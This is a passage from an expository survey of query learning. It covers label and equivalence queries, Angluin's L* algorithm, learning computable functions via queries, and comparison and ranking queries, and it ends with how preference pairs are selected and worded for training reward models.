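This took three equivalence questions and eight label questions. In general, a rule with m combinations of n features takes at most m + 1 equivalence questions and m × n label questions. Each counterexample shows the learner that a combination is missing, and the label questions show which of the counterexample's features are irrelevant. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists many other restricted types of DNF rule for which researchers have found efficient methods that use both kinds of question.

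Label questions alone would not be enough. Angluin's proof uses ten pairs of features, and the person accepts any flat that has both features of at least one pair. They also accept one secret combination, which has exactly one feature from each pair. There are 1,024 such combinations, and the learner can find the secret one only by trying them, because the verdict on any other flat doesn't depend on which combination is secret.

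The learner then needs 1,023 questions in the worst case, even if it may also ask subset questions or propose whole rules and hear only yes or no. With counterexamples, Angluin's algorithm needs at most 12 equivalence questions and 220 label questions. For twenty pairs, the learner needs 1,048,575 questions in the worst case without counterexamples and at most 862 with them.

Equivalence questions alone can fail just as badly. In an example adapted from Maass and Turan, the teacher has chosen one of 1,024 lockers, and ten lights show its number in binary. The rule to be learned covers that locker and whichever lights are on. The learner can identify the rule with ten label questions, one about each light. But if the learner can only propose complete rules, the teacher can keep replying "not that locker", and the learner may have to rule out 1,023 lockers one at a time.

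Neither kind of question is enough on its own for learning *regular languages*, which are rules about sequences that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading one symbol at a time. For example, a lock with buttons a and b might be open only when the number of b presses is 3, 7, 11 and so on, regardless of how often someone presses a. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* uses this rule as a worked example of Angluin's algorithm L\*.

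The learner keeps a list of sequences that lead to different states, and a list of endings that tell those states apart. At first it has only the empty sequence, so it proposes a lock that never opens. The teacher gives the counterexample bbb. The learner uses label questions to do a binary search along this sequence for the point where its proposed machine goes wrong. It finds that pressing b once leads to a new state, because bb opens the lock from there but not from the start. The next proposed lock has two states but still never opens, so bbb is a counterexample again. After more label questions, the learner has four states, and its third proposal is correct.

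Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the learner needs at most m proposals for a lock with m states. If the lock has k buttons and each counterexample is at most n presses long, the learner also asks up to about m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n label questions.

A learner that asks only label questions can never be sure it has found the right language, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite set of labels (lecture notes, University of Warsaw). The problem is still hard when the number of states is limited. A machine with 22 states can check for one secret string of 20 binary digits, and finding that string can take 1,048,575 label questions. L\*, which also makes proposals, needs at most 22 of them and about 1,550 label questions, provided no counterexample is longer than 20 digits.

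With equivalence questions alone, the learner would eventually find the right machine by proposing one after another. But Angluin proved in 1990 that the number of proposals needed can exceed any fixed power of the machine's size. The proof uses *approximate fingerprints*, which are cases where very few of the surviving hypotheses agree with the learner's proposal. A teacher who returns such a case as the counterexample eliminates only those few. In the secret-string example, each proposed string is its own fingerprint.

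Gavaldà (1994) showed in *On the Power of Equivalence Queries* that fingerprints are the only obstacle of this kind. If a hypothesis space has no fingerprints, some strategy succeeds with a moderate number of equivalence questions. Unlimited computing power between questions would not help in a space that has them, because the learner doesn't receive enough information.

### What determines the number of questions

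In *Uniform Characterizations of Polynomial-query Learnabilities*, Hayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues generalised this idea to every combination of Angluin's six kinds of question, with or without counterexamples. They call a question good if it eliminates a fair share of the surviving hypotheses whatever the answer. If the learner knows the maximum size of the rule's description, a moderate number of questions is enough exactly when a good question exists for every group of hypotheses that might survive. For example, with 1,024 hypotheses and questions that always eliminate at least a tenth of those remaining, 60 questions are enough. If the learner doesn't know the maximum size, it must also be able to confirm its final answer with a few questions.

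*Bounds in query learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2020) gives a bound for label and equivalence questions that depends on two numbers. One is the *Littlestone dimension*, d, which is defined by a game. An opponent presents cases one at a time, the learner predicts each label, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong. The dimension is the largest number of times the opponent can do this, whatever the learner predicts, while at least one hypothesis still fits all the labels. For the secret string it is 1, because the learner can predict "no" every time and the opponent can contradict only one such prediction. For the 1,001 cut-offs it is 9.

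The *consistency dimension*, c, depends on which sets of cases the learner may propose. For any set it may not propose, some of the set's labels are enough to rule out every hypothesis, and c is the number of labels needed in the worst case. When c is at least 2, the learner needs at most (c − 1) × d + 1 questions, including the final, correct proposal.

These two numbers explain the results for the secret string. If the learner may propose only single strings, it can't propose the empty set, and showing that no hypothesis matches the empty set requires a "no" label on all 1,024 strings. So c is 1,024 and the bound is 1,024 questions, 1,023 to eliminate the other strings and one to propose the last. If the learner may also propose the empty set, every set it still can't propose contains at least two strings, and "yes" labels on two of them show that no hypothesis matches that set. So c and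 the bound are both 2. The learner proposes the empty set, receives the secret string as a counterexample, and then proposes that string.

Some rules take many questions to identify. Suppose a person's opinions of 700 songs are completely independent, so that every combination of likes and dislikes is possible. Maass and Turan proved that a learner using both label and equivalence questions needs at least a seventh as many questions as there are songs, or 100 in this case, even if the learner may propose any set.

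### Can a person confirm a whole rule?

The flat-hunter can easily say whether they would take flat 500, but it is much less clear how they could confirm a rule about every flat they might ever see. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes equivalence questions as almost always infeasible in practice, although many systems can answer label questions. Angluin anticipated this objection and proposed a substitute for asking the teacher to judge the whole proposal. The learner draws random cases, obtains their labels, and checks whether the proposal agrees. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample, and if there is none, the learner accepts the proposal.

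The learner then gives up certainty. It accepts a probability δ of ending with a rule whose error exceeds ε. To keep to that, it tests its i-th proposal on

(1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i × ln 2)

random cases. A rule with an error of at least ε passes q such tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which is below e^(−εq). With the number of tests above, this is at most δ/2 for the first proposal, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third, and so on. The total stays below δ however many proposals the learner makes.

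For the flat-hunter with six features, setting both ε and δ to 5% means testing the first proposal on up to 74 random flats, the second on up to 88 and the third on up to 102. The person may have to judge 264 flats, besides answering the eight label questions used to learn the rule. A wrong proposal often fails early, which reduces the total, but the last test always runs to its full length.

A learner can also stay within the tolerance while making the only error that matters. If a guest avoids one of 100 ingredients and the learner settles on the wrong one, it misclassifies two ingredients, the one it named and the one the guest avoids. If the learner draws ingredients with equal probability, its error is 2%, well within a 5% tolerance, but the resulting dinner could still be dangerous.

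Confirming that a rule is exactly right can take an impractical number of labels, even when the test cases are chosen carefully rather than at random. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, studied circuits built from threshold gates, units that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. If the hypothesis space includes circuits with one more gate than the correct circuit, the learner has to check every combination of input values, because the extra gate can reverse the output for any single combination. With 20 binary inputs, that takes 1,048,576 labels.

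Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to recognise correct binary additions. Some made no errors in extensive checks but still made mistakes on a larger test set, and these models often failed on different inputs from one another.

Braverman and colleagues suggest a less demanding way to read an equivalence question. A company releases a system, and users object when they run into a mistake. Nobody has to examine the whole rule, and a lack of objections means only that the system is good enough for the people using it. Users may provide less information than Angluin's model assumes, since they often flag a response as wrong without giving the right one. With a yes/no label this loses nothing, because the right label must be the other one, but with k possible labels the number of rounds can grow by a factor of about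 k log k.

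## What can be learned at all with a given language and number of questions

L\* always finds the rule eventually, because every rule it considers fits a machine with a fixed number of states. A learner that allows for any rule a computer could follow may never find the right one, however many questions it asks. *Learning via queries* (Gasarch and Smith, 1992) studies what such a learner can learn.

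In this model, the learner has to identify a function f that gives a whole number for each input 0, 1, 2 and so on. It knows only that f is *computable*, meaning that some program produces f(x) for every x. The learner asks yes/no questions about f and from time to time names a program as its conjecture. It succeeds if it eventually settles on one program that computes f, whether or not it knows that it has done so.

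The learner must phrase its questions in a fixed *query language*. Every such language has numbers, variables, "and", "not", "equals", "for every x" and "there is an x". Some add symbols for addition, multiplication or order. In any of these languages, the learner can look up any value of f by asking questions such as "Is f(17) equal to 4?" It can also ask about infinitely many values at once, as in "Is f zero at every point above 17?"

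A passive learner in this setting receives every value of f in turn, starting with f(0), f(1) and f(2). Kinber and Zeugmann note in *Refined Query Inference* that a learner asking only about individual values can learn exactly what a passive learner can. Any advantage from asking must therefore come from general questions.

### What a general question adds

Suppose f starts 3, 0, 5 and is zero from then on. A learner that knows f ends in zeros can ask whether f is zero everywhere (no), at every input above 0 (no), above 1 (no) and above 2 (yes). It then looks up the first three values, and its first guess is a correct program. A passive learner can also reach a correct program by guessing after each value that only zeros will follow, but it never knows whether another nonzero value will appear.

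For some classes of functions, a passive learner cannot succeed even in this weaker sense. In an example that Kinber and Zeugmann take from Barzdin, either f is zero from some point on, or f(0) is the number of a program that computes f. A learner that can ask questions looks up f(0) and proposes that program. It then asks whether f is zero for all inputs, for all inputs above 0, for all inputs above 1, and so on. If an answer is yes, it switches to a program that lists the values up to that point and continues with zeros. It changes its conjecture at most once.

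No passive learner can handle both kinds of function. For any passive learner, one can write a program that outputs its own number and then zeros until the learner's conjecture predicts another zero. The program then outputs a 1 and goes back to zeros until the next such prediction. If the learner stops predicting zeros, it fails on a function that ends in zeros. If it keeps predicting them, it is wrong infinitely often about the function this program computes.

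### Why multiplication makes the difference

If the question language includes addition and multiplication, a single learner can learn every computable function f. The learner asks whether program 1 computes f, then whether program 2 does, and so on. Because f is computable, the teacher eventually says yes, and the learner's only conjecture is correct.

The question about a program can be restated in arithmetic because a single number can encode the complete record of a program's run, and addition and multiplication are enough to express the conditions for that record to be correct. "Does program e compute f?" becomes "For every x, is there a number that encodes a complete run of program e on input x, ending with the output f(x)?"

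If the learner may change its conjecture, simpler questions are enough. It can ask whether program e gives the right output on input 0, then on input 1, and so on, moving to the next program as soon as an answer is no. It eventually reaches the first program that computes f and stays there, although no answer ever confirms that the program is correct. Gasarch and Hird, in *Automata Techniques for Query Inference Machines*, credit both results to Gasarch and Smith.

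A passive learner cannot copy this method, because it can't tell a slow program from one that will never stop. A program might match the first 40 values of f and then run forever on the next input. Deciding in general whether a program stops is the *halting problem*, which no algorithm solves. Stephan (1995), in *Learning via Queries and Oracles*, points out that questions with addition and multiplication give the learner the answers to the halting problem. The teacher therefore supplies facts about programs in general as well as about f. A passive learner given the same answers could also learn every computable function.

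No learner can learn every computable function by asking questions that use addition and order but not multiplication, as Gasarch, Pleszkoch and Solovay (1992) proved in *Learning via queries in [+, <]*. Stephan's work contains a short way to prove this, starting from the fact that no passive learner can learn every computable function whose values are all 0 or 1.

1. Spread the values of g out along the number line, at points a₀, a₂, a₄ and so on. Put a 1 at each of the points a₁, a₃, a₅ and so on between them, and a 0 everywhere else. Call the result f.
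2. Choose the points so that the gaps grow extremely fast and each new point is divisible by a great many numbers. A program can then work out the answer to any question about f in this language from a finite number of f's first values.
3. The teacher's answers therefore contain nothing that the learner could not have computed from the data. If an asking learner could learn every such f, so could a passive learner.
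4. That passive learner could then recover every g, which is impossible.

The argument breaks down when the language includes multiplication, because no program can work out all the answers.

Gasarch and Hird proved that a learner cannot learn every computable function even if it can also ask whether a number is a power of two. A team of learners also fails, even if only one of them has to succeed and its program may be wrong at a fixed number of points.

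The structure of a question can matter as much as its vocabulary. *Learning via Queries with Teams and Anomalies* (Gasarch, Kinber and colleagues, 1995) compares questions that use only "there is" or only "for every" with questions that combine the two, such as "For every x, is there a larger y with f(y) = 0?" Some classes of functions can be learned with combined questions in the most basic language, but not with the simpler questions, even in a language that has addition and order.

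### How often the learner may change its conjecture

So far, the learner could change its conjecture any number of times before it settled. This does no harm if nobody acts on the early conjectures. Otherwise it makes sense to limit the number of changes, and questions become more valuable under such a limit.

Kinber and Zeugmann describe a class of functions f in which the last value above 1 is the number of a program for f. A passive learner can conjecture the latest value above 1, but it has to change its conjecture whenever another arrives, and no limit on changes is high enough for every function in the class. A learner that can ask questions waits until it is told that no more values above 1 are to come, then names the right program at its first attempt.

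The passive learner does eventually find a correct answer, which is an instance of a general result. Gasarch, Kinber and colleagues proved that whatever a learner can learn with one conjecture, another can learn with questions one level simpler if it may change its conjecture any number of times. Suppose the first learner would ask whether there is an x with some property. The second assumes that there is none and carries on, while checking x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If it finds such an x, it starts again with the corrected answer. The first learner asks only finitely many questions before it names its program, so the second restarts only finitely often.

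Asking questions cannot always make up for having one fewer change. Gasarch and Hird's proof uses a set W of numbers that lie very far apart. Suppose the learner knows that the correct set differs from W in at most three numbers. A passive learner can start with W and correct each difference it sees, which takes at most three changes. A learner limited to two changes cannot always succeed, even if it can ask questions that use addition and order. It can't ask whether the set differs from W, because its language cannot describe W. Whatever answers it has received, a set with one more difference fits them equally well. The same holds for any limit, so each extra change allows some learner to do more.

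A limit on changes also prevents a learner from learning some ordinary classes of functions. The *primitive recursive* functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose length is known before they start. All such programs stop, so a passive learner with no limit on changes can learn these functions by trying the programs in order and dropping each one at its first wrong value. But Gasarch, Pleszkoch and Solovay proved that no learner with a fixed limit can learn them all, even if it can ask questions that use addition and order.

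In *Asking questions versus verifiability*, Gasarch and Velauthapillai (1992) considered learners that conjecture only programs that stop on all inputs. Such conjectures are *verifiable* because anyone can run them and compare the results with the data. If these learners can change their conjectures any number of times, asking questions does not let them learn anything more. A passive learner can simulate the asking learner on every possible series of answers and list all the programs it would propose. Since each program stops on every input, the passive learner can test them in turn against the data until it reaches one that is never wrong.

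However, questions do help verifiable learners if the number of times they can change their conjecture is limited. For example, to learn functions whose values are all zero from some point on, a learner that asks questions needs one conjecture, while a passive learner may have to change its conjecture after every new non-zero value.

### A limit on the number of questions

If the first program that computes f is number 1,000,000, a learner that asks about one program at a time needs a million questions. It needs far fewer if it asks whether any of the first 1 program computes f, then any of the first 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 21 such questions it knows that the number lies between 524,289 and 1,048,576, and repeatedly halving this range finds it in 19 more. Forty questions are therefore enough for this function, but other functions need more.

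A model in which the learner reads all the values of f and asks finitely many yes/no questions makes it possible to vary the number of questions and the power of the language separately. In this model, no fixed number of questions is enough to learn every computable function, whatever the language. For example, a team of 1,024 passive learners could replace a learner that asks ten questions. Each member would assume a different series of ten answers, and the member with the true answers would succeed whenever the asking learner did. But Gasarch, Kinber and colleagues proved that for a team of any size, there is some class of computable functions it cannot learn.

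How much finitely many answers help depends on what the learner could find out alone. According to *Learning via Queries to an Oracle*, a passive learner gains nothing from finitely many answers to the halting problem, although unlimited answers would let it learn everything. Finitely many don't help because the learner can assume that each program in question runs forever and correct itself if the program stops, which happens only finitely often. The question "Does program e compute f?" is harder than whether a program stops, and for each function f, finitely many answers to such questions are enough to learn f.

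A *one-shot learner* may ask any finite number of questions but must get its only conjecture right. Jain and Kinber (2007), in *One-shot Learners Using Negative Counterexamples and Nearest Positive Examples*, studied such learners with label questions and with subset questions, which ask whether the rule covers everything in a proposal. With either kind, a learner allowed k + 1 questions can learn things that a learner allowed only k cannot, and no learner with a fixed limit can learn everything that one without a limit can.

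They also found that 2ʳ − 1 subset questions can replace r label questions. For example, three label questions can distinguish at most eight rules. A learner with subset questions can propose those rules one at a time, always choosing one that no other remaining rule contains. A yes means the proposed rule is the correct one, and seven noes leave only one rule.

A more informative answer can help a learner more than any number of extra questions. Suppose the learner asks the flat-hunter, "Would you take every flat on the list?" The answer "No, not flat 1,000" leaves 1,000 possible cut-offs. If the flat-hunter instead names the cheapest flat they would refuse, 618, the learner knows the cut-off. Jain and Kinber proved that some infinite hypothesis spaces can be learned with one subset question if the answer gives the smallest counterexample, but not with any number of subset questions if the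 counterexamples are arbitrary.

They obtained a similar result for corrections, modelled on how parents rephrase a child's ungrammatical sentence. In a correction, the teacher answers a label question with "no" and adds the nearest case that the rule covers. For example, answering "Would you take flat 1,000?" with "No, but I'd take 617" also ends the search in one question.

### When the teacher is a person

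The teacher in these theorems never errs or tires, and it also knows things that no real teacher could know. Gasarch and Hird write that the learner "magically" gets its answers. No algorithm can decide in general whether program e computes f, even when given a correct program for f to compare it with. Even "Is f zero at every point above 17?" can be undecidable, since f might stay at zero until some other program stops. A person can't be expected to answer such questions about arbitrary programs.

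The impossibility results still apply to people, because someone who sometimes errs cannot convey more through the same yes/no answers than a perfect teacher could. They matter less in practice, because they concern learners that must handle every computable function, and designers usually choose a much smaller hypothesis space. If that space is finite, like the list of cut-offs, label questions alone are enough to find the rule.

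General questions also have an advantage when the learner is asking people, though a weaker one. People often know general facts about their own rules without checking case by case. "I never take calls on Sundays" covers every future Sunday, which no record of past Sundays could do. But the person may have forgotten about emergencies, so the learner should treat "never" as an assumption and revise it if a case contradicts it, much as a learner that asks simpler questions does.

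Revising a guess helps little when the first mistake does serious damage. For example, a program that books a non-refundable flight is in effect a one-shot learner, so it has good reason to ask "Is there anything else I should know?" before it pays.

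## Asking people to compare or rank

A *comparison question* asks which of two or more cases is better, or lies further from a boundary. The flat-hunter, who has so far judged flats one at a time or responded to whole rules, could also say which of two flats they would rather have. This may be easier than giving a figure for their limit. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which a label question asks whether the patient in a photograph is ill, while a comparison question asks which of two patients looks healthier.

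A *ranking question* asks the person to put several cases in order, or to pick out the best few and order those. A *rating question* asks for a number or grade for each case, which gives both an order and the size of each gap. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, argue that numbers are an unnatural way to express a preference, and that ratings change with a person's mood. Relative judgements are easier to give and steadier over time, but they don't show how much the person likes the cases overall. For example, someone who prefers flat A to flat B may not want either.

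### What comparisons add to labels

Suppose a person is choosing paint from 64 shades, evenly spaced around a colour wheel. They like one point on the wheel least, their dislike fades equally on both sides of it, and they would refuse at most one shade. Geometrically, the shades are points on a circle, and a straight line separates the refused shade, if there is one, from the rest. A learner that can only ask "Would you accept this shade?" may have to ask about all 64, because each yes rules out only that shade as the one refused.

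Comparisons find the least-liked shade much faster. The learner first asks which of shades 16 and 49 the person likes less. Both are equally far from the boundary between shades 32 and 33, so the answer shows which half contains the least-liked shade. If the answer is 16, the learner compares shades 8 and 25, which separates 1–16 from 17–32. Six comparisons leave one shade. They cannot show whether the person would refuse it, since the answers would be the same if all 64 were acceptable, so the learner asks one label question to find out. This takes seven questions instead of 64, and n shades take about log₂ n comparisons and one label.

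Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, found a method that works for any set of points in a plane and any straight line dividing them. Labels alone may again require a question about every point. With comparisons, the learner proceeds in rounds:

1. It picks 30 undecided points at random and asks for their labels.
2. It uses at most 30 comparisons to find the accepted point closest to the line and the refused point closest to the line.
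3. It draws the outline of the accepted points and looks at the two edges that meet at the closest one. Neither edge leads towards the line, so every point in the wedge between them must be on the accepted side. The same reasoning gives a wedge of refused points.
4. It starts again with the points outside both wedges.

Each round has at least an even chance of settling half of the remaining points. A million points would take about 40 rounds on average, or 2,400 questions.

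Most people weigh more than two features. For example, a flat-hunter might score each flat on rent, size and commute, and accept it if the weighted total is high enough. Theorists call such a rule a *half-space*. Kane and colleagues proved that with three or more features, the learner may need on the order of n questions for n cases, even if it can ask for comparisons. This can happen when many different rules put the cases in the same order, because comparisons then cannot tell the rules apart.

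Either of two assumptions brings the number of questions back to roughly log n. One is that the description of each case has limited precision. If every case consists of N yes/no features, there are 2ᴺ cases. The number of questions needed to work out all their labels grows roughly as N² if the learner can ask for comparisons as well as labels, but exponentially in N if it can ask only for labels. This assumption is often reasonable for people, who see rents in whole euros and commutes in whole minutes.

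The other assumption is a *margin*, a strip on both sides of the boundary that contains no cases. The strip can be very thin, because the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/width. But the number of questions also grows with the number of features, and Kane and colleagues proved that a wide margin does not help if there are as many features as cases.

### Inference dimension

A single number, the *inference dimension*, explains all these results. It is the smallest k such that, in any group of k cases and under any rule, the answers about the other cases determine the label of at least one. For price cut-offs on a list of flats, k is 3. Given three flats, a person who would take the middle one would also take the cheapest, and a person who would refuse the middle one would also refuse the most expensive. Two flats are not enough, because a yes to the cheaper one doesn't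 determine the answer for the other. For straight lines in a plane, with comparisons allowed, k is 5. For half-spaces with three or more features, k is infinite without a further assumption.

Learning takes few questions when k is small. In any group of at least k cases, the answers about the others settle at least one case. Starting from 4k + 1 random cases, one can set aside a settled case and repeat until only k − 1 are left, so more than three-quarters of the cases are set aside. Answers about 4k random cases therefore settle one further random case with a probability above three-quarters. The learner can ask about such a sample, discard every case the answers settle, and sample again. Kane and colleagues show that this takes at most on the order of k × log k × log n questions. If the inference dimension is infinite, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε questions in the worst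 case.

An infinite inference dimension only means that some awkward set of cases exists, and real cases may never look like that. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020) replaced this worst-case measure with an average one, the probability that a random sample contains no case that can be inferred from the others. This probability is very low if few cases lie far from the rest and no thin slice of the space contains many cases. Normal distributions, for example, meet both conditions.

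For such distributions, the saving is exponential again. With d features, the learner needs roughly d × log(1/ε) questions to reach an error of ε. To get this saving, it must both choose its cases and ask for comparisons. When the cases fill a ball evenly, a learner that chooses its cases but asks only for labels needs a number of questions that grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)), or (1/ε)^0.8 for nine features. A learner that receives comparisons of random cases still needs on the order of 1/ε of them.

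The difference is larger for a learner that must never be wrong but may sometimes say "I don't know". With nine features, such a learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε)⁴ labels to keep the share of "don't knows" below ε. With comparisons, the number of questions grows only as the square of log(1/ε).

### A model of wavering choices

These theorems assume true answers, but people waver between things they like about equally. The usual model of this is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option a hidden value, and the probability that the person picks A over B is

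P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two values. Equal values give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every value changes nothing.

The *Plackett–Luce model* extends this to rankings. The person picks a favourite from the whole list, then from what is left, and so on, each time choosing an option with probability proportional to e raised to its value. For three flats with values 2, 1 and 0, the chance of ranking them from highest to lowest value is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%.

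Suppose the learner thinks there is a 30% chance that the flat-hunter cares mainly about the commute and a 70% chance that they care mainly about rent. It asks them to choose between flat A, which is close to work, and flat B, which is cheaper. For a commute-minded person, A is worth 2 more than B, so they would pick A with probability 0.88. For a rent-minded person, A is worth 1 less, and the probability is 0.27. The flat-hunter picks A. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are commute-minded becomes

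(0.3 × 0.88) / (0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.27) = 0.58.

One comparison has raised it from 30% to 58% without ruling out either hypothesis. A second such choice, between two other flats, would raise it to 82%.

The model treats each answer as independent, so the learner could in principle settle a close call by asking repeatedly. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues assume instead that a person who errs on a pair will give the same wrong answer every time. In one version of their model, the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as the two cases become more alike. Their learner sorts small samples approximately, keeps only the cases whose answers are probably right, and infers the rest from those.

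### Choosing pairs to train a reward model

Developers train reward models on people's choices between two responses, generally using the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each response a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 method selected pairs to show people by using several reward models and choosing the pairs on which their predictions differed most.

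Statisticians measure the value of a pair by its *Fisher information*, which describes how precisely an answer pins down the model's weights. If the responses differ in only one feature, by an amount z, it equals

p × (1 − p) × z²,

where p is the probability that the person picks the first response. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest for an even choice, where it is 0.25. At 95% it is 0.05, so a near-tie is worth about five times as much as an easy choice with the same z. A small change in the weights shifts the person's probable answer most when the two responses are close in value. But the responses also have to differ in some way, because z is close to zero if they say almost the same thing.

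Many selection methods consider only how uncertain the learner is about the gap in value between two responses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that they should also consider whether the learner already knows which response is better. Suppose the learner estimates that the gap is between 1 and 5 for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.4 for another. The first estimate is much less precise, but the whole range is positive, so the learner knows which response is better. The paper's method would select the second pair, where the gap could be positive or negative.

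Near-equal pairs are also the hardest for people to answer, and a single choice between two near-equal responses is weak evidence about which is better. If the gap is 1, the majority of 11 independent choices picks the better response 95% of the time. If the gap is 0.1, the same reliability takes about 1,100 choices. Asking about a near-tie can still help the learner estimate weights that apply to many other pairs, even though it is a poor way to find the better response in that pair. If the learner already knows that the two are tied, the information gain is zero, because the only uncertainty left is which one the person will happen to pick.

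The choice of whom to ask also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that multiply the gap by a reliability factor for each person, which lets the learner choose the pair and the person together. For a near-tie, the information from an answer grows with the square of this factor, so one answer from a person with a factor of 2 gives as much information as 16 answers from a person with a factor of 0.5.

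A designer can also choose the questions before any answers arrive. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate how often to ask about each list of options, whether people rate or rank them. Suppose only one list in 1,000 includes a flat with a garden. If lists were picked at random, about one question in 1,000 would include the garden, but their design uses that list far more often. For ratings, they proved that the squared prediction error falls roughly as d²/n after n questions about items with d features, however many lists there are.

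### How many labels selection saves

Recent tests on language models have given different results on how much the choice of pairs helps. The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported did not come from selection alone. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the selection rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They let each rule pick one pair of responses per prompt, drawn from 30 language models, and trained the same starting model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the improvement over that model, on scales from 0 to 1. The first column is an average over four benchmarks, and the second is a benchmark for reward models.

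| How the rule picks a pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The comparison with the most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two responses that may each be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good response and one probably poor one | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For fine-tuning, the rules that selected pairs with large gaps did far better than the rule that selected pairs by uncertainty, which did worse than random selection. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear contrasts give a less noisy signal than choices between two strong answers. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full set collected without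 active selection.

One of their baselines used no questions. It paired a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and treated the large model's response as better. This gave the highest fine-tuning score, +0.137, but only +0.100 for the reward model.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing comparisons deliberately rather than at random. The learner chose the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs of responses that the model itself rated furthest apart. Across several models of up to seven billion parameters, those trained this way beat the starting model no more often than those trained on random selections, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. The method helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, avoid runs in which its general abilities collapsed. All the responses came from the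 model in training, so there may have been few large gaps to find, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair responses from strong models with responses from weak ones.

In all three studies, a program supplied the choices. The savings are in the number of labels, but none of the studies measured how long a person would take to judge the selected pairs.

### How long comparing and ranking take

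Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, measured how long ranking takes. They asked 408 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to order New York hotels by dragging them up and down a list. Each hotel came with its guest rating, its price, and the travel times to Times Square and the nearest airport. Ranking l hotels took 5.33 × l seconds on average. Picking and ordering the best k of ten took 1.38 × k + 32.25 seconds. Ordering a few more of the ten added little time, evidently because workers spent most of their time reading about the hotels and forming an opinion.

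The table applies these formulas to four questions. The bits are the most an answer could carry if every possible answer were equally likely.

| Question | Seconds | Most bits | Most bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two hotels is better? | 11 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Which of ten is best? | 34 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Which three of ten are best, in order? | 36 | 9.5 | 16 |
| What is the order of all ten? | 46–53 | 21.8 | 25–28 |

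Sorting ten hotels by pairs would take at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, or nearly four minutes at this pace. Real answers give less information than the maximum, particularly if people are careless in ordering the hotels they don't care about. In a simulation with these costs, Zhao and colleagues let the learner choose the question with the highest information gain for each cent spent. The learner rarely asked for the best of ten. One version asked almost entirely for full rankings. Another moved towards pairs later, and reached a given accuracy for 20% to 24% less money than random questions.

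People may also prefer ranking, even when it is more work. Zintgraf and colleagues gave 50 Mechanical Turk users one minute with each of three types of question about job offers. Users compared the current favourite with a new offer (pairwise), inserted each new offer into an ordered list (ranking), or sorted offers into the best one, good ones and bad ones. In a minute, they answered about 15 pairwise questions and 8 to 10 of either other type. They rated ranking as too much effort slightly more often, and felt best understood when answering pairwise questions. But ranking was the type they most often said they would want in a real decision tool.

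All three types led to offers of similar quality, so ranking made up for the smaller number of answers. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect people liked seeing each new offer next to the earlier ones. The users were following a description of someone else's tastes, which let the team score the results but may have made the task unlike a real choice.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the tool on a real problem, choosing among 75 ways to set the traffic signals in a busy area. They answered 22 and 20 pairwise questions before they were satisfied, but only 8 and 12 ranking questions. Both preferred ranking, which led them to the same setting, while the pairwise questions led them to different ones. Ranking did not always save time, as one expert spent 6 minutes 14 seconds on it and 2 minutes 37 seconds on the pairs.

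### The wording of a comparison

People asked which of two options they prefer may judge by different criteria. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a driving game in which each move loses a point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. People watched two short clips of driving and chose one. Suppose one car collects coins while moving away from the goal, and the other heads straight for the goal but doesn't reach it before the clip ends. The first car has the higher score so far, but the second has made better decisions. A learner that assumes people judge by score will draw the wrong conclusion from the choices of people who judge by decisions.

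The team first taught everyone the scoring, then varied only the question, with nine people for each wording. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" made choices follow the score slightly more closely, and the effect was statistically significant. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made choices follow decision quality slightly more closely, but this effect was not statistically significant. Both new wordings still produced better reward models when the learner assumed that people chose by the matching criterion.

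The effect of a new wording can be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the car to a random place, the team asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The team wanted people to consider where each path ended as well as the points it earned, but the only significant shift was towards judging the decisions themselves.

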